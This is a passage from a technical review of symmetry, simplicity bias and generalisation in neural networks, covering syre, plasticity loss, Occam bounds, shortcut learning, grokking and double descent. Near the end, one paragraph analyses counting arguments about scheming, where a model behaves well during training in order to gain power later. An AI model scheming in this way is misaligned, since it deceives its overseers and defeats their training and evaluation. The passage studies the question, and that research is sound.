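| None | None | 70% | 46.8% | 22.2% |
| Head only | 0.01 | 0% | 46.2% | 32.5% |
| Head only | 0.1 | 0% | 46.8% | 31.7% |
| All | 0.01 | 0% | 45.4% | 32.4% |
| All | 0.1 | 0% | 44.6% | 30.7% |

They conclude that symmetry explains about 50% of the difference between the two layers. The table supports a slightly lower figure of 42%, since syre raised the best accuracy after the head by 10.3 points and the original gap was 24.6 points. Most of the gap remained after full rank was restored, so something else must make the last layer worse. Applying syre to all layers also lowered the accuracy before the head by 1.4 to 2.2 points, although the results have no error margins.

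### Loss of plasticity

A network that learns one task after another can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, which is distinct from forgetting old tasks. Ziyin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on ten versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels rearranged differently. With ordinary weight decay, the network's rank fell from task to task and collapsed completely after the sixth. With syre, the network stayed close to full rank and its test accuracy held steady.

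The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning, where a simulated four-legged robot had to keep walking while the friction of the ground changed every 5 million steps. Averaged over five runs, the ordinary network's rank and reward fell quickly. Syre maintained both and did better than weight decay alone.

Removing symmetry may not be the reason for this success. Syre pulls the weights towards small random values, much as regenerative regularisation, an earlier remedy for loss of plasticity, pulls them towards their initial values. Either penalty could help simply by returning the network to a state from which it can learn.

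The causes of plasticity loss are still disputed. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) lists dormant neurons, falling rank and interference between gradients among the proposed mechanisms, and reports a similar decline in networks trained alternately to learn data and to forget them. Dormant neurons and falling rank fit an explanation based on symmetric states, but interference between gradients has no obvious link to symmetry. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work that seeks an explanation in the curvature of the loss.

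It is also unclear how general plasticity loss is. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) raises the question of whether it depends on abrupt changes between tasks. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) extends the question to language models and cites a 2026 conference paper, *Weight decay improves language model plasticity*. If that result is general, weight decay can preserve the ability to learn even though it also makes symmetric states more stable.

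### Accuracy on ordinary tasks

Ziyin and colleagues tested syre on a standard task, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times. Test accuracy did not change significantly for offsets below 0.2, which is a fifth of the usual size of the initial weights.

This null result could mean that Syre broke up blocks of similarly behaving neurons without affecting accuracy, or that it left them largely intact. Ziyin had earlier found such blocks in ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, so this network does seem to approach symmetric states. Syre may have left them intact because, with the recommended offset of 0.01, two neurons that weight decay has drawn together could settle at weights that differ by only about 1% of the usual initial size. They might still count as identical under the 10% threshold that Chen and colleagues used. Ziyin and colleagues report only this network's accuracy,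 not its degree of symmetry, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

The asymmetric architectures of Lim and colleagues make a larger change. The table gives average accuracies for a graph network that predicts research papers' subjects from their citations, and for small ResNets that classify CIFAR-10 images. Held-out accuracy is validation accuracy for the graph network and test accuracy for the ResNets.

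| Network | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, standard | 84.6% | 71.6% | 13.0 |
| Graph network, σ-asymmetric | 70.8% | 70.1% | 0.7 |
| Graph network, W-asymmetric | 70.7% | 70.1% | 0.6 |
| Small ResNets, standard | 74.8% | 73.8% | 1.0 |
| Small ResNets, W-asymmetric | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0.0 |

Accuracy on held-out data fell in every case, by almost ten points for the ResNets. Training accuracy fell further, so the gap between the two shrank. Losing a useful bias towards simple functions should have widened the gap, because the networks would still have fit the training data while doing worse on new data.

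Slow training probably explains part of the drop. Standard ResNets took 11 epochs on average to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas the most asymmetric ones took up to 72. The ResNets in the table trained for between 10 and 40 epochs, so training may have ended too early for many of the asymmetric ones. The asymmetric networks also had fewer trainable weights, 60,634 compared with 78,042.

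### Paths between solutions

Removing symmetries had a much clearer effect on the loss landscape. Two networks trained from different starting points may learn similar features but store them in different neurons. Averaging their weights then mixes unrelated neurons, and the averaged network usually performs badly. Lim and colleagues measured this with the loss barrier, which is the test loss of the averaged network minus the average loss of the two original networks. They compared their architectures with Git Re-Basin, which reorders the neurons of one network to match those of the other.

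| Network and dataset | Standard | Git Re-Basin | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.188 | −0.006 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet, 8 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, citations | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

The W-asymmetric networks had the lowest barriers throughout, but the two networks in each pair shared the same fixed weights, which may have helped to line up their neurons. The trained graph networks were almost as far apart in weight space as standard ones. The landscape also became smoother along the straight line from the initial to the trained weights. The training loss fell steadily along this line for only 26.3% of standard ResNets, compared with 87.3% of σ-asymmetric ones and all 300 W-asymmetric ones. In the fully connected case, Ziyin and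 colleagues found that syre did about as well as the W-asymmetric network.

Formally removing a symmetry may have little practical effect, because neurons that are no longer exactly interchangeable can still be nearly so. Networks with the σ-asymmetric activation function provably have no permutation symmetry, yet they kept much of their barrier. Lim and colleagues also tried to put the neurons in a fixed order by giving them fixed random biases, but the ResNet barrier was no lower than in the standard network. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) finds that breaking an architecture's symmetry is not enough to remove the barriers, and that the effect depends strongly on the data.

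### Bayesian training

Symmetries are a particular problem for Bayesian methods that approximate the posterior with a single Gaussian. Every reordering of a network's neurons gives another peak of the same height in the posterior, and one Gaussian cannot cover them all. Lim and colleagues therefore expected W-asymmetric networks to be easier to train with these methods.

On CIFAR-10, a standard 16-layer fully connected network failed to train and reached 13.5% test accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the W-asymmetric version reached 55.2%. The differences were small for the other networks. Accuracy rose from 56.4% to 57.1% for an eight-layer fully connected network and from 56.8% to 58.4% for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, and stayed at about 82% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Most of the W-asymmetric networks also learned faster than the standard ones. Shrinking the standard ResNet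 to the same number of trainable weights as the W-asymmetric one made little difference to its accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the parameter count does not explain the W-asymmetric ResNet's advantage on that dataset.

The failure at 16 layers may be due more to depth than to symmetry, because large fixed weights could help signals pass through a deep network. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the fixed weights could affect optimisation in ways unrelated to symmetry. These results concern how well a Gaussian can approximate the posterior. Keeping a single ordering of the neurons would not change the exact posterior over functions.

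### Whether removal hurts generalisation

Networks did not overfit more without symmetries in any of these experiments. Syre improved results where networks had collapsed and changed little on a standard image task, and the asymmetric architectures overfitted less. This counts against the idea that exact symmetry is the main source of the simplicity that helps networks generalise.

The results are compatible with a simplicity bias that comes from the parameter-function map, since syre leaves that map unchanged and permutation symmetries do not affect which functions random weights are likely to produce. They also do not rule out a benefit from near-symmetry, since small offsets allow neurons to remain almost identical or almost inactive. A more decisive test would measure how similar the neurons are, break that similarity without slowing training, and compare test errors at equal training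 error.

### Symmetry added on purpose

Researchers also build symmetry into networks when they know the task has one. In an equivariant network, transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. For example, if the network predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule, rotating the molecule rotates the predicted forces. This is a symmetry of the data, but *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* notes that building it into an architecture almost always introduces new weight-space symmetries. Equivariant networks can learn from fewer examples, but this is not evidence that weight-space symmetries help on their own, because the networks also contain correct information about the task.

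Equivariant networks can be difficult to train, and several studies have found small benefits from relaxing the constraint. One possible reason is that there are different ways to enforce the same symmetry. Suppose a network with two inputs must give the same output when the inputs are swapped. One design pairs two hidden neurons, with incoming weights (a, b) and (b, a) and equal biases and outgoing weights. In another, each neuron weights both inputs equally, but the two neurons can have different weights and biases. The designs overlap only when the paired neurons in the first design are identical. If the target needs the second design, a network restricted to the first may get stuck at the overlap, although an unconstrained network could move from one design to the other.

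In *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, Xie and Smidt analyse this problem for equivariant networks whose hidden neurons are permuted when the input is transformed. Such a network is an ordinary fully connected network with constraints on its weights. They prove that the symmetries of the unconstrained network can create points with zero gradient, and even false minima, among the weights that the constraint allows. They also trained one equivariant network to imitate another of the same architecture. The constrained network got stuck where the theory predicts false minima, and removing the constraint sometimes allowed it to escape.

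The freed network stayed equivariant, but its final weights correspond to a different way of enforcing the same symmetry in the hidden layer. Xie and Smidt therefore suggest reconsidering how the hidden layers represent the symmetry. In these cases, the particular constraint on the weights caused the trouble, and the task's symmetry was still worth keeping.

### The argument for an intermediate degree

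Ziyin and colleagues conclude that symmetry is neither good nor bad in itself. Too much symmetry makes training slow and may lead it into low-capacity traps, while a network with no symmetry may have too much capacity and overfit. They suggest the right degree of symmetry might therefore be crucial for both optimisation and generalisation.

Their experiments support the first part of this argument, at least when weight decay is strong or the tasks keep changing. They also show that syre can vary the degree of symmetry. In one test, they minimised

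(w·w)² − wᵀBw

over a vector w of 1,000 weights, where B is a random symmetric matrix. Reversing the component of w along any eigenvector of B leaves the value unchanged. Of the methods they compared, only syre moved smoothly between solutions with a low value and solutions with little symmetry. However, the lowest value requires w to lie along a single eigenvector, with the other 999 components at zero. The best solution is therefore almost completely symmetric, and since the test involves no new data, it cannot show that an intermediate degree generalises best.

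The second part of the argument, that too little symmetry leads to overfitting, has no direct support in Ziyin and colleagues' data. In the closest experiment, they trained two-layer networks to imitate a random network after replacing up to 80% of the labels with random ones. As the noise increased, the ordinary network's rank fell, while the syre network's stayed the same. We would expect this if symmetry helps a network limit its capacity when the data are unreliable. But they report only the rank for this experiment, so we don't know whether the ordinary network also made fewer errors on clean test data.

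## When the simplest fitting function is the right one, and when it is not

Random weights, Bayesian selection and gradient training all favour simple functions to some degree, at least in common architectures. This helps a network on new data only if the function it has to learn is also simple by the same measure. Occam's razor is the rule of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Learning theory offers several arguments for it, but experiments have found tasks where it fails.

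### Why a simple fit is less likely to be luck

A wrong rule can fit the data by chance, and this becomes more likely as the number of candidate rules grows. Suppose a function gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of new examples. The probability that it still gets m independent training examples right is at most

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

If a class H contains |H| functions, all chosen before anyone sees the data, the probability that at least one such bad function fits is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound, which appeared earlier without a derivation. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits all the training data has

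error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ functions have a description of at most 100 bits. If one of them fits 10,000 training examples, then with 99% confidence its error on new data is at most 0.75%. The bound rises to 7% for descriptions of up to 1,000 bits and to 69% for 10,000 bits, which is higher than the 50% error rate of random guessing between two classes.

This derivation doesn't use simplicity. The same guarantee would hold for 2¹⁰¹ functions chosen at random, however complicated they were. But almost certainly none of them would fit, because each matches 10,000 two-class labels with probability 2^(−10,000). Short descriptions are useful only if some function with a short description fits, which depends on the data.

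The argument doesn't require excluding complex functions either. Instead of giving every function the same share of the failure probability δ, one can give f the share δ·2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity. These shares add up to at most δ, and the bound for a function that fits becomes

error ≤ (K(f)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Each function's bound now depends on its own description length, however many other functions the network can express. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a version that allows some training errors:

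true risk ≤ empirical error + √[(K(f)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

Goldblum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to choosing between models. Suppose an engineer tests 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples and keeps the best. Replacing K(f)·ln 2 with ln(10⁸) in their formula gives a bound on the chosen model's true error: with 99% confidence, it exceeds the validation error by at most 2.4 percentage points. They quote 3.4 points, a looser bound than their formula gives.

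### Compression and the structure of real data

Learning can also compress data. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of CIFAR-10 to someone who already has the images. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the 50,000 training labels take about 166,000 bits. If both parties have a model that gives the correct label probability p, that label takes only log₂(1/p) bits. If p = 0.9 for every label, the full set takes about 7,600 bits. The sender has to transmit the model too, so this saves bits only if the model can be described in fewer than about 158,000 bits.

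Random labels almost never compress. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length have a description at least k bits shorter than the string, which for k = 100 is less than 1 in 10²⁹. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried, by far more than would be plausible if the labels were random. The Inception network that memorised random CIFAR-10 labels could not have compressed them. Anyone with the images could recover the labels from its weights, so the weights must take about as many bits to describe as the labels.

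The finite-class bound already links description length to error, so compression doesn't give a separate reason to expect good predictions. Compression is useful here for testing whether real labels have structure, and the labels Goldblum and colleagues compressed clearly do.

Other evidence for structure is less direct. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 35 out of 3,072. They also cite studies in which networks performed equally well with less than 10% of their original parameters. But the dimension estimates describe the images, not the labels. If the MNIST labels were shuffled, the images would still have about 15 dimensions, but no simple rule would fit the labels. Researchers also tend to work on tasks that networks can learn, so success on those tasks is weak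 evidence about data in general.

Goldblum and colleagues partly addressed this selection problem by using networks on data they were not designed for. They turned tabular records, such as those for predicting airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. Convolutional networks favour local patterns, which are meaningless in these images. The networks still generalised well, and the bound based on description length came close to the measured test error. Goldblum and colleagues attribute almost all of this generalisation to simplicity bias.

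### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch result mentioned earlier, which goes back to a theorem David Wolpert published in 1996, seems to rule out any general advantage for simple functions. Suppose, for example, that a target assigns one of two classes to each of three inputs, and a learner sees the labels of two of them. Two of the eight possible targets fit those labels, and they disagree about the third input, so any prediction there is right for one target and wrong for the other. Averaged over all targets, every learner therefore gets 50% accuracy on unseen inputs, including one that always picks the most complicated function that fits.

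Goldblum and colleagues reply that this average gives nearly all its weight to targets that no real task resembles. Almost every labelling in a uniform average is incompressible. They prove a version of the theorem that makes this explicit. For n random labels from C classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has a training loss of at least

ln C − (ln 2 / n)·(K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c),

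where c is a small constant. On a million random two-class labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe has a loss of at least about 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. It cannot even fit the training data. Real datasets are not like this, so Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of how to build models.

This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. The theorem shows that no learner's success follows from logic alone, so a preference for simplicity needs some premise about the world. The compression results support such a premise for the datasets tested. Extending it to new datasets relies on induction, and David Hume pointed out in 1748 that justifying induction by its past success is circular. Every learner depends on some premise of this kind, so the circularity is not specific to Occam's razor. Teney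 and colleagues conclude more modestly that simplicity is a good assumption on average but not necessarily the best one for a particular task.

### Simple in which language

The standard reply to the earlier objection that description length depends on the encoding language is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. If a program that interprets language A inside language B takes 5,000 bits, then no function's shortest description in B is more than 5,000 bits longer than in A. For a function that takes a million bits in A, that is at most half a percent longer. But if two functions take 100 and 200 bits in A, a difference of up to 5,000 bits can easily give the second the shorter description in B.

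The bounds above hold in every language, provided that we choose the language before seeing the data. But ordinary targets have long descriptions in a strange language, which makes the bounds useless for them. In practice, the bounds' usefulness depends on whether the functions people want a network to learn have short descriptions in that network's "language".

Goldblum and colleagues found some agreement between their own measure of simplicity and the probabilities that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to number sequences. They measured a sequence's simplicity by the length of the shortest expression that generates it from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i generates 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with this length, and larger versions of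 GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probability than smaller ones did. GPT-3 had trained on a large amount of human text, so the agreement may come from the text as much as from the architecture.

Description length also ignores running time. As Goldblum and colleagues note, a transformer performs a bounded amount of computation for each input, so it cannot run many of the short programs that need a large number of steps, even though they are simple by description length.

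A network's architecture fairly literally sets the language in which functions are described, because the coding argument behind the complexity bound gives shorter codewords to functions that random weights produce more often. Changing the activation function changes these probabilities, and so changes which functions are simple for the network. Researchers can therefore search for the activation function that best suits a task and check whether it favours simpler or more complex functions than ReLU does.

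### Learning the activation function

Teney and colleagues (2025) ran this search on more than 20 datasets. They represented the activation function as straight segments joining about 50 points spaced evenly between −5 and 5. The heights of the points are adjustable, so the function can be smooth, jagged or periodic, and unlike ReLU it can fall as well as rise.

Two nested loops then adjust the network and the activation function:

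1. The outer loop splits the available data into a training part and a validation part, and gives a network new random weights.
2. The inner loop trains the weights on the training part while the activation function stays fixed.
3. The outer loop measures the loss on the validation part and changes the heights of the points by a gradient step that reduces it.
4. The process repeats with a new split and new weights.

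After the search, Teney and colleagues fixed the activation function and trained networks with it from scratch in the usual way. The search optimizes only for low loss on held-out data, so any change in complexity is a by-product.

They measured complexity by total variation along 200 lines between training inputs with different labels. Before adding up the changes in output along each line, they subtracted the straight line between the outputs at its two ends, so that a linear function scores zero. This lowers the variation of the one-neuron solution in the opening example from 1 to 0 and leaves that of the two-neuron solution at 5.

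On a regression version of Fashion-MNIST, their ReLU networks reached 53.1% accuracy and their networks with the learned activation reached 57.2%. Accuracy was still 56.7% when the outer loop minimised the training loss instead of the validation loss. Most of the gain on this task therefore came from making the activation function adjustable, and rewarding generalisation added only half a point.

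### Where ReLU is near the best and where it is not

For image classification, Teney and colleagues ran the search with fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs. Learned activations raised accuracy slightly on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on the other two. Searches that started from ReLU ended at a smooth curve very similar to GELU, which many modern networks already use. Searches that started from a flat line ended at wave-like functions that performed about as well. ReLU is therefore close to one of the best solutions the search found, although it isn't the only good one.

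The same networks gave different results on the same tasks with regression, in which the network outputs a single number and the nearest class number counts as its answer. The table gives the accuracies of networks with four hidden layers.

| Dataset | ReLU | Activation learned on the same dataset | Activation learned on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% | 76.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9% | 75.1% | 72.8% |
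| SVHN | 42.9% | 54.1% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% | 17.4% |

The activations learned for regression had more irregular shapes than those learned for classification, and the networks that used them computed functions with higher total variation. Accuracy rose with complexity in regression but not in classification. This fits the claim that ReLU networks are too simple for these regression tasks.

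The tasks are unusual, though, because images that look alike can have very different targets. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes in an arbitrary order, from 0 for aeroplanes to 9 for trucks, and the digits 1 and 7 look similar but are six units apart. A good solution has to jump between distant values, which should be difficult for a ReLU network. Predicting a quantity that varies smoothly with the input may not need such a complex function.

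The activations were also quite specific to their datasets, so a more complex bias helped only when it suited the data. The activation learned on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on MNIST from 76.7% to 57.6%. Three of the four dataset-specific activations did worse than ReLU on average across the four datasets.

Tabular data provide a more natural test. In a table of customers or electricity prices, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the correct answer. Decision trees handle this well because they split the data at a threshold in one column at a time. On 16 real classification datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. Networks with learned activations closed the gap, as did networks that used tanh(αx) with α tuned for each dataset. The best networks, which applied a separate learned function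 to each input column before the first layer, sometimes did better than the trees. Their outputs had sharp boundaries parallel to the axes, much like a tree's.

The best complexity varied between tables. On some, accuracy peaked at low complexity and ReLU did quite well, whereas on others it peaked at high complexity and the learned activations had a larger advantage. These results are compatible with those of Goldblum and colleagues, whose convolutional networks also generalised on tables. A general bias towards simplicity can account for most of a network's accuracy on a table, and the network can still be less accurate than a method whose bias fits the table better.

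Teney and colleagues also made small random changes to the trained weights. Around the best solution for one tabular dataset, these changes usually gave functions more complex than the solution itself. Around the ReLU solution, they gave much simpler functions. Teney and colleagues conclude that complex functions fill more of the weight space in the better architecture, so the simplicity bias comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable result of SGD.

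Complexity is only part of the explanation. On the regression version of SVHN, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations had different accuracies at the same total variation, so the search must have improved something else as well. The experiments used small, fully connected networks and ran on a single laptop, so they do not show whether large modern architectures have the same weakness.

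### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a simple feature that predicts the labels in the training data but is unreliable elsewhere. For example, a classifier that separates swans from bears by colour fails on polar bears. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) recounts a 2019 example in which the language model BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another by checking whether they shared words and phrases.

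Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, designed datasets in which they controlled how simple each feature was. In one, every example had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to predict the class. Along the first coordinate, the two classes lay on opposite sides of zero, so a single linear boundary separated them. Along each of the others, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them required a boundary with four pieces. Shah and colleagues also rotated the data at random so that the simple coordinate did not appear as a single input.

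To find out which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled some of them between test examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex coordinates did not change its predictions and hardly changed its confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates. When the researchers removed the simple coordinate, networks of the same size learned the complex ones from the same amount of data and reached 100% accuracy. The networks could therefore express and learn the complex rule, but did not when a simple one was available.

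Images gave the same result. Each image had an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 picture, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the car and truck pictures alone.

The finite-class bound does not prevent this failure because it only limits error on new data from the same source, where zeros still appear above cars and the digit rule is perfect. If the source changes so that the digits no longer match the pictures, the bound no longer applies. The training set supports both rules equally well, and no measure of simplicity can show which one will still hold after the change.

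Simplicity bias can also do harm when the training and test data come from the same source. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples, so that a rule based on it was right only 95% of the time, while every complex coordinate still predicted the class perfectly. Networks with one or two hidden layers reached test accuracies of 94.0% to 94.9%, and shuffling the simple coordinate again reduced their accuracy to chance. They fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training data, so they must have memorised many of the uninformative examples instead of learning a complex coordinate. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not solve the problem. In the other experiments, neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs removed the bias.

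These datasets are artificial, and networks trained on real images may not ignore complex features so completely. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites work in which networks trained on data with misleading features had still learned the reliable ones but gave them too little weight. Retraining only the last layer on suitable data was enough to recover the reliable features.

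Researchers attribute shortcuts, like simplicity bias in general, either to how much of the parameter space simple solutions fill or to the training process. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tested networks on images where several features predicted the label equally well, and found that they relied on colour rather than orientation. Solutions using the simpler features, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, also filled far more of the parameter space. On photographs of faces, ethnicity was an easier shortcut than age, so an otherwise harmless preference for simple functions can have unfair results. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) instead derives the effect from training, proving that a few neurons come to dominate a two-layer network when the initial weights are small. It also suggests that training to a very low loss strengthens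 this bias and may make the network harder to adapt to new tasks.

Teney and colleagues tested both explanations by changing only the activation function. They combined MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from all ten classes, again with matching labels. A small ReLU network relied on the digits, and its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing when only the CIFAR-10 picture was informative. They then learned two activation functions, one using validation data in which only the digit predicted the label and the other using validation data in which only the picture did. Each activation function shifted the network towards the corresponding feature, so the architecture strongly influences which shortcut a network takes.

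Training dynamics mattered too. Even with the activation learned for pictures, the network was less accurate on the pictures than one trained on unambiguous pictures, and with enough training steps it went back to relying mainly on the digits. The method also needed validation data that showed which feature was the right one. This extra information resolved the ambiguity, and the original training set doesn't contain it.

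### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking, the long delay between memorising and generalising, in 2022. They saw it in small algorithmic tasks such as modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Addition modulo 27 has 27 × 27 = 729 possible pairs of inputs. A network might train on 80% of them and be tested on the rest.

A table of the 583 training answers for modular addition takes about 2,800 bits, and the rule takes far fewer. The function that generalises is therefore much simpler, by description length, than one that memorises the table and guesses elsewhere. A network that memorises first cannot be following description length closely. A pattern that repeats every 27 steps is complicated for a ReLU network, because each neuron contributes only a single bend.

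Teney and colleagues proposed that grokking results from a mismatch between the task and the network's bias. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons and no weight decay, first with ReLU and then with activations learned for each task. The activations learned for modular addition looked like sine waves, whose frequency varied between versions of the task. On addition modulo 27, networks with the learned activations generalised about ten times sooner than ReLU networks, and the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising nearly disappeared.

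The benefit carried over to other tasks. Across 22 algorithmic tasks, ReLU networks had an average accuracy of 19.9%. Networks with an activation function learned on a single task averaged 54.0% across all 22, and those with one learned jointly on all the tasks averaged 61.5%. This suggests that the tasks share a type of structure, such as repetition, that is hard for ReLU networks to express.

The tenfold speed-up shows that the delay depends on the match between network and task. It does not mean that less computation was necessary overall, because the search had already used many training runs to find a suitable activation. The result is compatible with two other accounts that Teney and colleagues cite. One attributes grokking to SGD learning slow variations before rapid ones, and the other attributes it to initial features that are poorly aligned with the target. A better match can also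 have a drawback, since some networks with learned activations lost test accuracy when training continued, whereas ReLU networks that had grokked kept theirs. Teney and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

### Counting arguments about goals

Alignment researchers disagree about whether similar arguments can predict the goals of trained AI systems. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith examined scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. One argument for expecting scheming is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whereas a model that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific one, so there are more schemers for training to find. Another is that, among so many possible goals, some will be simpler than the intended one. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same kind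 of counting predicts severe overfitting, because most functions that fit the training data are wrong elsewhere, yet networks usually generalise. This is a good objection to any argument that treats all goals as equally likely. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, that training could produce schemers in many ways and nobody has given a strong reason why it would not. The comparison with overfitting is also limited, because ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data. Like a shortcut, an unintended goal could produce the intended behaviour throughout training and testing, and different behaviour only in new situations. Simplicity bias could then favour either goal, depending on which is simpler for the network to represent.

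## Whether there is a best balance between expressivity and regularisation

Accuracy peaked at different levels of complexity across the tabular datasets that Teney and colleagues tested, so no single strength of simplicity bias suited them all. Regularisation is anything that biases training towards simpler functions, such as weight decay or stopping early. When there is only one number to learn, we can calculate the best amount of regularisation exactly.

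### Shrinking an average

Suppose we want to estimate a number θ from n observations, each equal to θ plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Their average has no systematic error, but its variance is σ²/n. Multiplying it by a factor c between 0 and 1 reduces the variance but pulls the estimate towards zero. The expected squared error is

(1 − c)²θ² + c²σ²/n.

The term (1 − c)²θ² is the squared bias from shrinking the estimate towards zero, and c²σ²/n is the remaining variance. The table gives their sum for θ = 1 and σ² = 4.

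| Factor c | Error with n = 4 | Error with n = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full shrinkage) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.278 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| 1 (no shrinkage) | 1 | 0.111 |

With four observations, ignoring the data (c = 0) and using them without shrinkage (c = 1) give the same error, and c = 0.5 halves it. With 36 observations, the best factor is 0.9, and c = 0.5 is worse than no shrinkage. In general, the best factor is θ²/(θ² + σ²/n), where θ is the true value, σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of observations. This factor rises towards 1 as the noise disappears or the number of observations grows.

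A penalty has the same effect. The number m that minimises Σ(xᵢ − m)² + λm² is the average of the xᵢ multiplied by n/(n + λ). The best λ is σ²/θ² = 4 for every n, but the factor rises from 0.5 at n = 4 to 0.9 at n = 36 because more data outweigh the same penalty. If the loss is an average over the examples, as it usually is for networks, the equivalent penalty is γ = λ/n, which falls from 1 to 1/9 over the same range.

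### Double descent

Classical statistics applies the same reasoning to the size of a model. Too few parameters lead to high bias and too many lead to high variance, so test error follows a U-shaped curve that is lowest at an intermediate size. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that test error can fall again as the model grows further, which they called double descent.

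In one experiment, researchers trained two-layer networks on 10,000 MNIST images, keeping the incoming weights at random values and fitting only the outgoing ones. When several settings of the outgoing weights fitted the data perfectly, they chose the one with the smallest norm. As they added hidden neurons, the test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 neurons, where the network could only just fit the data and its predictions were useless. With more neurons, the error fell below its earlier minimum and was lowest in the limit of infinitely many.

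A linear model with one training example shows where the peak comes from. With a single weight, the fitted slope is y/x, so noise in y causes a large error when x is close to zero. With d weights, the smallest-norm fit divides by ‖x‖², a sum of d squares that is rarely close to zero when d is large. For standard Gaussian inputs, the noise adds σ²/(d − 2) to the expected test error when d is at least 3, and an infinite amount when d is 1 or 2.

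A larger set of functions can also contain simpler ones that fit the data. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with one-dimensional inputs, a network with 4,000 random ReLU neurons gave a smoother curve than one with 40. The norm of the solution, scaled to allow for the number of neurons, was about 159 for the larger network and about 695 for the smaller one.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same shape in fully trained ResNets, convolutional networks and transformers. They define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error. Test error peaks when this number is close to the training set size. More data can therefore raise test error by moving the peak to the size of the network in use. For some translation models, increasing the training set from 4,000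 to 18,000 sentences increased the test loss.

Wrong labels make the peak higher. The ResNets' test error on CIFAR-10 levelled off near the threshold when the labels were clean, but formed a clear peak when some were random. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports that two-layer networks trained on 4,000 MNIST images showed a peak only when some labels were wrong. A peak can also appear without added label noise, as it did for ResNets on CIFAR-100.

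### What tuned regularisation does to the curve

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, examined whether the peak remains when the penalty has the right strength. One of their examples is a linear model with 500 weights, Gaussian inputs, true weights of total squared length 1 and noise of variance 0.25. They prove that the best penalty is

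λ = dσ²/‖β\*‖²,

where d is the number of weights and β\* is the vector of true weights. Here λ = 125, whatever the number of examples, and with one weight the formula reduces to the σ²/θ² of the shrinkage example. The table gives the expected test error above the unavoidable noise, calculated from standard formulas for Gaussian data.

| Training examples | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
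| 50 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
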